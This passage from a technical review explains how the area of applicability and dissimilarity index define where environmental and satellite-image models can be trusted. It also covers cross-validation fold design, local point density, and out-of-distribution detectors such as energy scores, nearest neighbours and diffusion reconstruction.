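The area of applicability (AOA) consists of every pixel with a DI of at most T. Removing the outliers prevents one isolated training site from enlarging the AOA. Some papers, including *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), use Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁) itself as the threshold. This limit can't be lower than T, so the resulting AOA is the same or slightly larger.

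Meyer and Pebesma illustrate the procedure with training points in two scaled and weighted predictors, split into three folds. The average distance between the points is 124.1. One training point lies 90.28 from the nearest point in another fold, so its dissimilarity index (DI) is 90.28/124.1 = 0.73. A boxplot of the DIs of all the training points, calculated the same way, sets the threshold. A new point lies 114.05 from its nearest training point, so its DI is 114.05/124.1 = 0.92. That exceeds the threshold, so the new point is outside the area of applicability. Thresholds below 1 are normal because nearest neighbours are usually much closer together than average pairs.

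In the six-site example, if each site is its own fold, the training DIs are 0.27 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.31, and only the familiar pixel is inside the AOA. If each group of three sites is held out together instead, the threshold rises to 1.38 and all four pixels are inside. An AOA mask is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the folds used to calculate it.

The AOA is the area where the cross-validated error should hold on average, but the error at any single pixel can differ from that average. For example, if a map with values from 0 to 1 has an RMSE of 0.07 inside the AOA, every pixel could be wrong by about 0.07, or 98% could be wrong by 0.05 and 2% by 0.35. For a crop map with a cross-validated accuracy of 85%, a user should expect about 15% of the pixels inside the AOA to be mislabeled.

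A model with poor predictors has a high cross-validated error, but its AOA may still cover a whole country, because the AOA does not require the error to be small. Outside the AOA, the error is unknown, though it may be low if the relationship the model learned still holds there. Meyer and Pebesma call the AOA a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them.

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that an accuracy figure and its AOA should be considered together, because a very high figure from random cross-validation may apply to only a small part of the map. In the paper's example, the cross-validated accuracy matched the map's true accuracy better within the AOA than across the whole map.

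### Choices that move the boundary

Two teams can follow this recipe with the same data and draw different masks, partly because there are many ways to measure a predictor's importance. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) maps the AOA of a forest model across the Carpathians on a 100-metre grid. It weights predictors by their "gain" in XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another. Gain measures how much the splits on a predictor improved the fit. Measuring importance by shuffling the predictors instead could rank them differently. Meyer and Pebesma recommend whichever measure is most accurate for the algorithm in use, and concede that weighting has no formal statistical justification.

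The scale of a predictor matters too. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm changes the distances but not a random forest's predictions, which depend only on the order of each predictor's values. In millimetres, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 2,000 and 2,100. On a logarithmic scale, the first pair is 14 times as far apart as the second. With the logarithm, more desert and less rainforest would count as unfamiliar.

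Euclidean distance also counts overlapping predictors separately. If a model includes both the mean temperature and the temperature of the warmest month, an unusually hot pixel is far from the training data on both axes, largely for the same reason. Mahalanobis distance corrects for such correlations, and CAST offers it as an option. However, Meyer, Milà and colleagues state in the package's 2026 manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*, that they have tested only the Euclidean version. If a user supplies no model, CAST weights all the predictors equally.

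Another choice is how many neighbours to use. If only the nearest one is used, a single unusual training site can make a pixel seem similar to the training data, so CAST can also report the local point density, the number of training points within the threshold distance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* ranks pixels by their average distance to the five nearest training pixels, but uses the standard DI to map the AOA.

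That paper also shows how the calculation changes when the predictors are embeddings. It uses two published sets, AlphaEarth and Tessera. It standardises each dimension of Tessera but leaves AlphaEarth as released, because the AlphaEarth vectors already have a length of one. It also computes distances after converting the embeddings into sparse codes, in which only a few features are active at a time. It does not rescale these codes, because the size of an activation carries information and rescaling changes which features dominate the distance.

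The computation is simple but grows with the map, because the software compares every pixel with every training point. A map with 80,000 pixels and 50 training points requires calculating 4 million distances. For larger areas, CAST can compute the training DIs and threshold once, then process the map in tiles.

### Tests on simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma tested whether the cross-validated error holds inside the AOA. This required the true value at every pixel, which no field survey provides, so they simulated it. They took 19 climate variables for Europe, such as the maximum temperature of the warmest month, and combined six of them into an artificial target. Varying the formula gave 81 targets. For each target, they drew three random samples at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 points), giving 81 × 4 × 3 = 972 mapping tasks. In every task, they trained a random forest of 500 trees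 on all 19 variables, estimated its error by random ten-fold cross-validation, and predicted all 81,796 pixels.

Inside the AOA, the true error agreed with the cross-validated error on average. Outside it, the true error was considerably higher.

One example used 50 randomly placed training points and a target between 0 and 1 that averaged 0.31. The cross-validated RMSE was 0.08, and the threshold was a dissimilarity index (DI) of 0.64. The most important predictor had eight times the weight of the least important. DI values ranged from 0 to 2.89 and averaged 0.25, with the highest values in the Alps and on Norway's west coast.

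| Part of the map | RMSE | Correlation between prediction and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AOA | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Whole map | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Outside the AOA | 0.44 | below zero |

One can estimate roughly how much land the mask removed from the three RMSE values. The whole map's mean squared error is the area-weighted average of the errors inside and outside the AOA, so if q is the share of pixels outside, then 0.10² = (1 − q) × 0.07² + q × 0.44², which gives a q of about 3%. Those few pixels account for about half of the map's total squared error. The mask removed so little because most of Europe resembled one of the 50 sites. It might remove far more of the map if a model were applied to another continent.

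The DI also correlated with the true absolute error across the map, with a coefficient of 0.71, compared with 0.62 when all the predictors had equal weight. Weighting should help here, since 13 of the 19 predictors did not directly affect the target. The spread of predictions among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a different pattern from the true errors.

The exact threshold seems to matter less than the principle. In their 2020 preprint, Meyer and Pebesma tried six quantiles of the training DIs as cut-offs and chose the 95th percentile, because the cross-validated and true errors then differed by only 0.002 on average over the 972 tasks. In the detailed example, this gave a threshold of 0.59 and an RMSE of 0.38 outside the area of applicability. They selected the percentile on the same simulations, so the close match was partly a result of that selection. The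 whisker rule that replaced it is a general convention for outliers, so its agreement with the true error is somewhat stronger evidence.

All 972 tasks favour the method because the target was an exact function of the predictors, with no measurement error, no missing causes and the same relationship everywhere. The model could therefore fail almost only under conditions that its samples did not cover, which is what the DI measures. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between DI and error where the predictors explain the target poorly. They also tested only random forests, on one continent, although the formulas work with any model that provides importance values.

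### Converting the index into an expected error

A mask treats pixels with DIs of 0.05 and 0.60 alike if both values fall below the threshold. For users who need more detail, Meyer and Pebesma use existing cross-validation results to convert the DI into an expected error.

Each training point has a DI and a prediction error from the round in which it was held out. The procedure sorts the points by DI, moves a window of ten points along the sorted list, and computes the RMSE within each window. It then fits a smooth curve to these values, constrained so that the expected error never falls as the DI rises. The curve converts the DI of each pixel inside the AOA into an expected RMSE.

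Users can set their own limit from the curve that relates expected error to the dissimilarity index (DI). Suppose the curve gives an expected error of 0.05 at a DI of 0.1, 0.10 at 0.3 and 0.18 at the threshold of 0.5. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.10 would withhold predictions for every pixel with a DI above 0.3, including many inside the area of applicability.

Ordinary cross-validation leaves few training points with a high DI, so there is little data at the upper end of the curve. Meyer and Pebesma therefore repeat the cross-validation ten times with different folds. For each repeat, they group the training points into clusters in predictor space and hold out each cluster in turn. The number of clusters ranges from one per point down to three. With few clusters, each held-out point is far from the remaining data, which tests the model on less familiar conditions. In a variant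 of the detailed example with clustered samples, this extended the curve from a DI of 0.50 to 0.79. The AOA also grows, because the cross-validation now measures the model's error at those distances, but the added pixels have higher expected errors. Meyer and colleagues point out that users then have to redraw the mask with the new threshold.

In the same variant, the curve fitted the windowed errors well, with an R² of 0.82 for the single cross-validation. Over all 972 tasks, however, the expected error explained little of the variation in the true error inside the AOA, with an average R² of 0.21.

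The two figures measure different things. Averaging over a window removes most of the scatter between individual points, whereas the true error of a pixel includes it. Even if a group of pixels has an RMSE of 0.10, some will be almost exactly right and others wrong by 0.20. The correlation of 0.71 between DI and error also covered the whole map, including the pixels with extreme values of both. The mask removes those pixels, which leaves a narrow range of DIs and less variation in error for them to explain.

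On real maps, the conversion will probably explain even less, because labels contain errors and models lack some of the relevant predictors. Meyer and colleagues note that the expected error reflects only dissimilarity and suggest other methods, such as quantile random forests, for the remaining uncertainty. An R² of 0.21 may be enough to shade a map in a few broad zones of expected error, but too low for choosing between neighbouring fields.

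## How do sampling and cross-validation change the area of applicability?

As the six-site example showed, splitting the same labels differently for cross-validation changes the AOA. The change is largest when the labels are clustered, for example because a field team recorded many plots around each village or took dozens of pixels from every field.

### One model, two masks

Meyer and Pebesma show the effect in the published version of their simulation, which has 500 training points in 50 clusters across Europe. They calculated the area of applicability once with random folds and once with folds that held out whole clusters.

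| Folds | Cross-validated RMSE | AOA | True RMSE inside the AOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | small | 0.022 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.036 | much larger | 0.046 |

Points in the same cluster have similar predictor values. With ten random folds, about 90% of the points have their closest neighbour in another fold, so most of the training DIs are tiny, as is the threshold. When whole clusters are held out, the nearest eligible neighbour lies in a different cluster, which raises the threshold. The measured error also rises, because the model has to predict conditions less similar to its training data.

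The choice of folds barely affects the predictions. It mainly determines which error the mapmaker reports and the area it applies to. The lower error holds for land very similar to the clusters, while the higher one is an average over a much larger area that includes that land. If the smaller area made up a quarter of the larger one (a share invented for illustration), an RMSE of 0.022 there and 0.046 overall would imply about 0.052 on the rest.

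Either pairing of error and area is defensible, but it is a mistake to report the error from random folds with a map of the larger area, where the true error was more than twice as high. Even in the correct pairings, the true errors were 16% and 28% higher than the cross-validated ones.

Published maps show similar gaps between random and spatial folds. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* cites a reanalysis of the global nematode map in which R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. For a global map of specific leaf area (leaf area per unit of dry mass), the figures were 0.62 and 0.30.

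### Matching the folds to the map

Holding out whole areas can test a model on harder predictions than the map requires, as Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If the training sites are spread evenly over a country, every pixel has a site nearby, and removing a whole province creates a gap that doesn't exist when the model makes the real map. In their simulations, spatial folds badly overestimated the error in such cases. Random folds underestimated it when the sites were clustered, as supporters of spatial folds had already argued.

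Nearest neighbour distance matching (NNDM) avoids choosing between the two by building folds that resemble the actual prediction task. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe a version that works with any chosen number of folds, k:

1. Measure the distance on the ground from each pixel to its nearest training site. Let G_map(r) be the share of pixels with a site within distance r.
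2. Measure the distance from each training site to its nearest fellow site. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those of the pixels, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the sites into clusters by their coordinates. Try up to 100 different numbers of clusters, and merge the clusters into k folds each time.
4. For each candidate set of folds, measure the distance from every held-out site to the nearest site outside its fold. Let G_CV(r) be the share with a distance of at most r.
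5. Keep the candidate with the smallest area between the two curves:

$$W=\int_0^{\infty}\left|G_{\text{CV}}(r)-G_{\text{map}}(r)\right|\,dr$$

W is in units of distance. If the two sets of distances are the same size, W is the average absolute difference between them after sorting each set and pairing them in order. Suppose four pixels lie 10, 20, 30 and 40 km from their nearest sites. Random folds that leave four held-out sites 1, 1, 2 and 2 km from the remaining data give a W of 23.5 km. Folds that leave them 15, 20, 35 and 40 km away give a W of 2.5 km, so the procedure would choose these folds over the random ones.

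The original NNDM held out one site at a time and needed a separate model for each. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, the k-fold version cut the time for assigning folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested matched folds on a simulated target for the Iberian Peninsula. They drew 100 training sites in each of five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. Matched folds gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five patterns. Random folds didn't give reliable estimates for clustered sites, and spatial folds mostly overestimated the error. In a second simulation, estimates were worse when W was larger, and W explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the true RMSE. A mapmaker can compute W without any labels from the new region, so a large value gives early warning that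 the error estimate may be unreliable.

Because matched folds depend on the area being mapped, the AOA threshold does too. A map of one well-sampled province may get random folds and a strict threshold, while a map of the whole country, made with the same model and labels, gets widely separated folds and a looser threshold. A pixel in the province could then be outside the AOA in the first map but inside it in the second. The model is no more accurate at that pixel in the second map, but the error reported with that map is higher.

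NNDM also matches distances on the ground by default, which can differ from the predictor-space distances behind the AOA threshold, especially in mountains.

### Between interpolation and extrapolation

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* makes the general case for such methods, which it calls prediction-domain adaptive evaluation. It argues that interpolation (predicting between training sites) and extrapolation (predicting in a new region) are two ends of a continuum, although mapmakers often treat them as separate problems with separate kinds of folds. For example, a country with ten dense clusters of sites has large unsampled gaps within the outer boundary of the data. Nowosad (2026), in *A prediction-domain adaptive approach to spatial machine learning model evaluation*, states the underlying assumption that distance to the nearest observation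 is a proxy for the difficulty of a prediction.

The paper tests this by extending a simulation by Wadoux and colleagues, in which random forests predict forest biomass in the Amazon basin from 28 predictors. It runs the simulation 100 times for each of four sampling designs: sites spread at random, sites missing from some areas, clustered sites, and sites confined to one region while the map covers another. Matched cross-validation folds gave reliable error estimates for the first three designs.

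With the fourth design, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error. However the sites from one region are divided, they cannot reproduce conditions in another region that none of them have. So better folds cannot replace a mask when a model is applied in a different region. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) also found that no cross-validation method was accurate once the dissimilarity between the sample and the area to be mapped reached 90%.

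### Samples that favour some kinds of land

A sample can misrepresent a mapped area in ways other than distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, simulated samples of 200 observations that were random, clustered or concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient. Matching geographic distances removed the bias in the estimated error for the clustered sample, but not for the one concentrated at one end of the gradient.

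Their remedy is to weight the errors. They hold out one point at a time, along with its neighbours within a buffer of varying size, which produces easy and hard tests in many environments. They then choose weights wᵢ so that the tests have the same mix of distances and environmental conditions as the map, and estimate the map's error as

$$\hat{R}=\sum_i w_i L_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where Lᵢ is the squared error of test i. In an invented example, 80% of a country's air-quality stations are in cities, where the mean squared error is 9, and 20% are in the countryside, where it is 3. The unweighted average is 7.8, an RMSE of 2.8. If cities cover only 5% of the map, the weighted average is 3.3, an RMSE of 1.8.

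Brenning and Suesse found the same pattern in a real map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany. Half of the 503 stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more. Weighted estimates of the RMSE were typically 15–35% lower than the others, so ordinary cross-validation had probably overestimated the error. No complete map of the true values exists to confirm this.

Crop labels more often err in the other direction, because field teams skip small or remote fields. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, simulated six common collection practices in five European regions where farmers' declarations provide a label for every parcel. They chose regions where they expected large effects. In Goriška, Slovenia, random folds overstated macro-F1 by 0.19 when the simulated campaign favoured large parcels. Holding out 5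 km blocks overstated it by 0.18. Matched folds overstated it by 0.19 using distances on the ground and by 0.14 using distances between embeddings. Weighting reduced the overstatement to about 0.06 because it makes the few small parcels the campaign visited count for more, which rearranging labels into different folds cannot do.

Biased sampling does not always distort the score. Sampling near roads changed it by 0.02 or less in all five regions, presumably because roadside parcels were about as easy to classify as the rest. In Kenya, by contrast, Zaytar and colleagues examined a roadside dataset from helmet-mounted cameras, labeled as crop or non-crop. Macro-F1 was 0.93 with random folds and 0.76 with blocks, while their weighted estimate was 0.61. Trees cover 44% of the mapped area but were underrepresented in the labels.

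The weighted figure is itself shaky, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.82. Only a few of the 2,478 labels resembled the under-sampled land, and these received most of the weight. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give similar precision, was 20:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If no label represents a condition at all, weighting cannot help.

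This kind of bias can also affect the error a mapmaker reports for the AOA. A few small labelled parcels may bring thousands of similar parcels inside the AOA, while large parcels still dominate the average error. Weighting changes that average but doesn't change the AOA.

### When a probability sample is possible

A mapmaker who can collect new labels can estimate the map's accuracy from a probability sample, without having to approximate the map's conditions. Every location in the mapped area has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the pattern of the training sites. Wadoux and colleagues recommend this approach, and *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* agrees that any other method is a proxy. With 400 randomly chosen pixels, the margin of error for a map that is 85% accurate is about ±3.5 percentage points.

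The same visit can test the mask if the sample includes land on both sides of its boundary. In Meyer and Pebesma's detailed example, only about 3% of the map lay outside the AOA, so about 12 of 400 randomly chosen pixels would fall there. It would make sense to sample that part more heavily and correct for the oversampling in the overall average.

Many projects can't do this because the land is inaccessible or the fieldwork is too expensive, and large databases that pool other people's surveys usually have no common sampling design. In these cases, matched folds with an AOA are a reasonable fallback. Cross-validation remains useful for choosing predictors and settings before the final test.

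### One training point or many

Even with well-chosen folds, the AOA does not account for how many training points support a prediction. Leaving out outliers when setting the threshold keeps an isolated training point from raising it, but locations with predictor values similar to that point's still fall inside the AOA.

Suppose the six-site example from the previous section gains a seventh site at 16 °C and 1,000 mm of rain, in the middle of the gap. If each site is its own fold, the new site's DI is 0.59. The boxplot rule discards that value, and the threshold is 0.33. The pixel in the gap now has a DI of 0, the best possible value. Pixels with the same rainfall are also inside the AOA if they are within about 3 °C of the new site's temperature. The model's predictions for all these pixels depend heavily on one measurement, which might be a data-entry error.

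Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore proposed the local point density (LPD), the count of nearby training points that CAST reports. For a pixel k and the AOA threshold T, it is

$$\mathrm{LPD}_k=\#\left\{i:\ \frac{d(k,i)}{\bar d}\le T\right\}$$

They illustrate it with three new points. The first has ten training points within the threshold distance, so its LPD is 10. The second has one, so its LPD is 1. The third has none, so its LPD is 0 and it lies outside the AOA. The first two look the same on an AOA mask. In the seven-site example, the pixel in the gap has an LPD of 1, while the familiar pixel, at 11 °C and 500 mm, has an LPD of 3 despite its higher DI.

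Schumacher and colleagues tested whether the local point density (LPD) predicts errors better than the dissimilarity index (DI). They simulated a target variable for Europe from climate variables, much as Meyer and Pebesma had. They trained one random forest on 100 randomly placed sites and another on ten clusters of ten sites, with cross-validation folds matched to each sampling design. They then fitted curves to the cross-validation results to predict the RMSE from either the LPD or the DI, and compared the predictions with the true errors inside the area of applicability (AOA).

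| | Random sites | Clustered sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of map inside the AOA | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Average LPD of the pixels | 18 | 31 |
| Cross-validated RMSE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE inside the AOA | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| R² of errors predicted from the LPD | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| R² of errors predicted from the DI | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The LPD tracked the true error better than the DI in both cases. Inside the AOA, pixels with few supporting points had errors above the cross-validated RMSE, and pixels with many had errors well below it. The LPD was often low where the DI predicted the error poorly.

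Like the earlier DI curves, these R² values describe averages over groups of pixels, not individual pixels, and they come from only one random and one clustered sample. The typical gap between predicted and true RMSE fell from 0.030 to 0.020 for the clustered sites, but only from 0.013 to 0.011 for the random ones. In some areas of the clustered map, the LPD greatly overestimated the error.

The table also shows why LPD is hard to compare between models. The clustered sample produced the larger AOA and the higher average LPD, yet its predictions were worse. Widely separated folds raise the threshold, so points that are farther away count as similar. LPD also doesn't account for whether the points are independent, so ten pixels from one field add as much as one pixel from each of ten fields.

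### Few supporting points in the western Amazon

Schumacher and colleagues applied the method to a map of plant species richness in South America, with 703 vegetation plots as training data. A selection procedure kept five predictors, including annual mean temperature and annual rainfall, from 19 climate variables and elevation. The model's cross-validated R² was 0.53.

The DI was highest in Patagonia, parts of the Andes and stretches of the west coast, and some of this land fell outside the AOA. The western Amazon had a low DI, so an AOA mask would leave it on the map. But its LPD was also low, compared with a continental average of 50 and a maximum of 163, so the fitted curve predicted larger errors there than the DI had suggested. Nobody has measured species richness at every pixel, so we can see where the two indices disagree but not which is right. The comparison does suggest where another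 field campaign would be most useful.

### Limits of counting points

Like the tests of the DI, these simulations used a target that the predictors explained well. Schumacher and colleagues expect the LPD to track errors less closely when the predictors explain the target less well. Adding points with the same predictor values doesn't help if an unmeasured factor, such as grazing or irrigation, determines the outcome. But one point can be enough where the target changes slowly and the measurements are accurate. Schumacher and colleagues also tested only smooth, bell-shaped responses and call for trials with more complicated ones.

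The LPD uses the AOA threshold, so it depends on the folds in the same way. Random folds on clustered data would give large parts of a map an LPD of 0. The LPD also depends on the particular model's importance weights, so Brenning and Suesse prefer it as a supplementary diagnostic and do not use it to weight their validation errors.

The amount of computation is also an obstacle for detailed satellite maps, as it is for the DI. The South American map, with 226,962 pixels and 703 plots, takes about 160 million distance calculations, and a national map at 10-metre resolution can have billions of pixels and many more labels. Schumacher and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the training data or stopping the count at a chosen maximum. Capping the count loses little useful information if the user mainly needs to distinguish one supporting point from twenty.

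## How do detectors recognise unfamiliar satellite images?

The dissimilarity index compares predictor values, which works well for predictors with a stable meaning, such as annual rainfall, but poorly for raw images. If a picture of a village shifts sideways by ten pixels, almost every pixel value changes, although the content barely changes. Detectors for neural networks therefore compare quantities that the network computes from an image, such as class scores, an embedding, or the activations (the outputs of individual units) in one of the network's layers.

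Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained network without retraining it. Others, such as the Dirichlet prior networks that Gawlikowski and colleagues used, need special training. A post-hoc detector gives each image a score S and flags every image that scores below a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher S means a more familiar image. The threshold is often set so that 95% of held-out familiar images pass.

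Many of these methods are available in free software. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three open-source packages on shifts between remote-sensing datasets. It finds trade-offs between how well the packages detect shifts and how fast they run, which matter on a drone with little computing power.

### Confidence and energy

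The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the same number that users read as the model's confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}=\max_k\, p_k$$

Confidence-based detection relies on the network being less confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. This fails in the invented example of the oil palm plantation, where the model was 90% confident about natural forest and 96% confident about the plantation. Any threshold high enough to flag the plantation would also flag the natural forest.

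The energy score uses the class scores s₁ to s_K before the softmax turns them into percentages. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, write it as

$$S_{\text{energy}}=T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/T}$$

where T is a constant, usually 1. The sum is then the denominator of the softmax formula, so the score keeps the overall size of the class scores, which the percentages lose. Lowering all three scores for the natural forest pixel by 10 would cut its energy score from 3.7 to −6.3, so an image that matches no class well can stand out.

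The energy score still fails to flag the plantation, which scores 4.4 against 3.7 for natural forest. The plantation's greenness and lack of seasonal change raise its forest score, which raises its energy score. Detecting the plantation requires information that the class scores don't include.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it can hold differences that the handful of class scores do not. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's embedding z lies from the nearest class mean μ_c:

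$$S_{\text{Mah}}=-\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each dimension varies in the training data and which dimensions vary together. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the class mean is at (0, 0). The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.1 from the mean. But the two dimensions normally rise and fall together, so the second point is much more unusual. Its Mahalanobis distance is 4.7, compared with 1.6 for the first.

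A class mean can be a poor summary of the class. If "forest" includes boreal and tropical forest, the mean may fall in the empty space between them. In the earlier example of six climate sites, the pixel in the gap between the cool, dry sites and the warm, wet ones has exactly the sites' average temperature and rainfall, so its Mahalanobis distance from their mean is zero.

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid means by measuring the distance to individual training images. This is much the same idea as the dissimilarity index, but in embedding space and without importance weights. Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, average the distance to the k nearest training embeddings z₁ to z_k:

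$$S_{\text{kNN}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(z,z_i)$$

They use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not their length, and set k to 5. In the plantation example, if the embedding consists of greenness and seasonal change, the straight-line distance between the plantation and the natural forest pixel is 0.18. If forest pixels in the training data are normally within 0.05 of each other, a threshold of 0.1 would flag the plantation. In a real network, this works only if the embedding preserves the difference between plantation and natural forest.

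Dimitrić and colleagues trained four networks on 27 types of urban scene, such as harbours and parking lots, from NWPU-RESISC45, a collection of overhead images. They tested whether detectors could separate urban images from four kinds of unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC for the most accurate network.

| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 18 rural types of scene from the same collection | 0.96 | 0.91 |
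| Photographs of food | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Photographs of objects and animals | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| New types of scene from another overhead collection, PatternNet | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The gap is wider at a practical threshold. When set to accept 95% of the urban images, MSP also accepted 50% of the rural ones, while nearest neighbours accepted 21%. The number of neighbours (k) had little effect until it became large. Averaged over the four tests, nearest neighbours accepted 14–15% of unfamiliar images for k from 1 to 50 and 19% for k = 200.

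The PatternNet test is the most relevant to a new region because its images of familiar scene types also came from PatternNet. A harbour in the new collection looked somewhat different from the harbours used for training, so its embedding was further from theirs and harder to distinguish from that of a truly new type. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report larger losses in *OpenEarthSensing*, where detectors' average performance fell by about 20–30% when the angle, height or resolution of the images changed.

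A more accurate classifier didn't always make a better detector. The network used for the table had an accuracy of 95.3% on urban scenes and a nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.87 on PatternNet. Another network, with an accuracy of 95.0%, had an AUROC of 0.90.

### Clipped and binarised activations

ReAct, short for rectified activations, changes the numbers from which a network computes its class scores. Unfamiliar images often produce a few very large activations in the layer before the class scores, and these can push one class score up. ReAct caps every activation h at a limit c before computing the energy or another score:

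$$\bar h=\min(h,\,c)$$

Suppose the forest score is the sum of four activations. A familiar forest image gives 1.0, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, a total of 3.9. An unfamiliar image gives 0.1, 5.2, 0.0 and 0.3, a total of 5.6, so it gets a higher forest score than the familiar forest. Capping each activation at 1.5 leaves the familiar forest at 3.9 and lowers the unfamiliar image to 1.9.

Neuron activation patterns (NAP) is another nearest-neighbour method, but it ignores the exact size of each activation. It records each activation as 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low, then counts the positions in which an image's pattern differs from the most similar training pattern. For example, an image with the pattern 10110010 has a distance of 1 from a training image with the pattern 10111010, because the two differ in one position.

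Ekim and colleagues object that ReAct and NAP improve detection but reduce accuracy on familiar images. This loss seems avoidable. With ReAct, a mapmaker can take the class from the original activations and use the clipped ones only for the detector's score. NAP, as they describe it, only compares activations, so it doesn't need to change the ones used for the prediction.

### Reconstruction with a diffusion model

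All the scores so far depend on a network trained with labels, but diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, don't need labels. During training, developers add random noise of varying strength t to images, and a network D learns to estimate the clean original. D should restore images like those it was trained on more accurately than others, so the restoration error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity.

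A simple version adds noise to an image, removes it in one step and compares the result with the original. Because the outcome depends on the random noise, Le Bellier and Audebert average over several attempts. Their own method, ODEED (for "ODE encoding decoding"), replaces the random noise with a fixed path from the image x towards noise and back. For the type of diffusion model they use, the path follows the equation

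$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x-D(x,t)}{t}$$

A solver follows this path from the image to a chosen noise level t₀, then retraces it to produce a reconstruction x̂. The score is

$$S_{\text{ODEED}}=-\,d(x,\hat x)$$

where d is either the mean squared difference between pixels or LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people.

ODEED measures familiarity only indirectly, through a reconstruction error that arises because the solver takes only 20 steps, or 5 at low noise levels. This error grows where the network's output changes abruptly along the return path. With infinitely small steps, the path would recover every image exactly, familiar or not.

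Le Bellier and Audebert tested diffusion-based detectors on SpaceNet 8, which has 5,864 pairs of satellite images from Germany and 17,660 from East Louisiana, taken before and after floods. They trained the diffusion models separately for each region, using only images from before the floods. The detectors had to recognise images from after the flood, images with visibly flooded roads or buildings, or images from the other region. For comparison, they computed MSP and nearest neighbours from a network trained with labels to map roads and buildings. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for Germany and then for Louisiana.

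| Method | After the flood | Visible flooding | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.81 |
| One-step denoising, pixel error | 0.29 / 0.42 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.34 |
| One-step denoising, LPIPS | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| ODEED, pixel error | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.61 |
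| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.68 |

ODEED is the best method for detecting images of floods but performs poorly when the region changes, which is the case that matters for a regional map. Nearest neighbours is the best or nearly the best method in that case. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that ODEED's diffusion model generalises well enough to reconstruct images of the other region at low noise levels, while the features of a network trained to map roads and buildings are more specific to its training region.

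The 0.86 and 0.34 for one-step denoising suggest another problem with reconstruction. The detector ranks the other region's images as less familiar when trained on one region, but as more familiar when the regions are swapped. The most likely reason is that one region's images are harder to reconstruct whichever region supplied the training data, perhaps because they contain more detail. The reconstruction error would then measure how complicated an image is. A simple autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, shows the same reversal, with 0.85 and 0.28.

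A threshold set in one region may also not work in another. In Le Bellier and Audebert's tests, a diffusion model trained on Louisiana detected images from after the German floods almost as well as the German model did (0.84 against 0.88 for ODEED with LPIPS). But the reconstruction errors of familiar and unfamiliar images both shifted in the new region, so a user would have to reset the threshold there.

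The diffusion models were also slow to train, taking about 48 hours each. In a preliminary test on clouds, an image's average brightness gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the diffusion model. However, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the clear images, the diffusion model let fewer cloudy ones through.

### Comparing images with text

Vision-language models place images and written descriptions in one embedding space, so that a picture of a harbour lies close to the words "a harbour". A detector can flag an image as unfamiliar if it lies far from the descriptions of all known classes. This appeals to mapmakers with few labelled images, because the class names supply some of the information that labelled images would otherwise provide.

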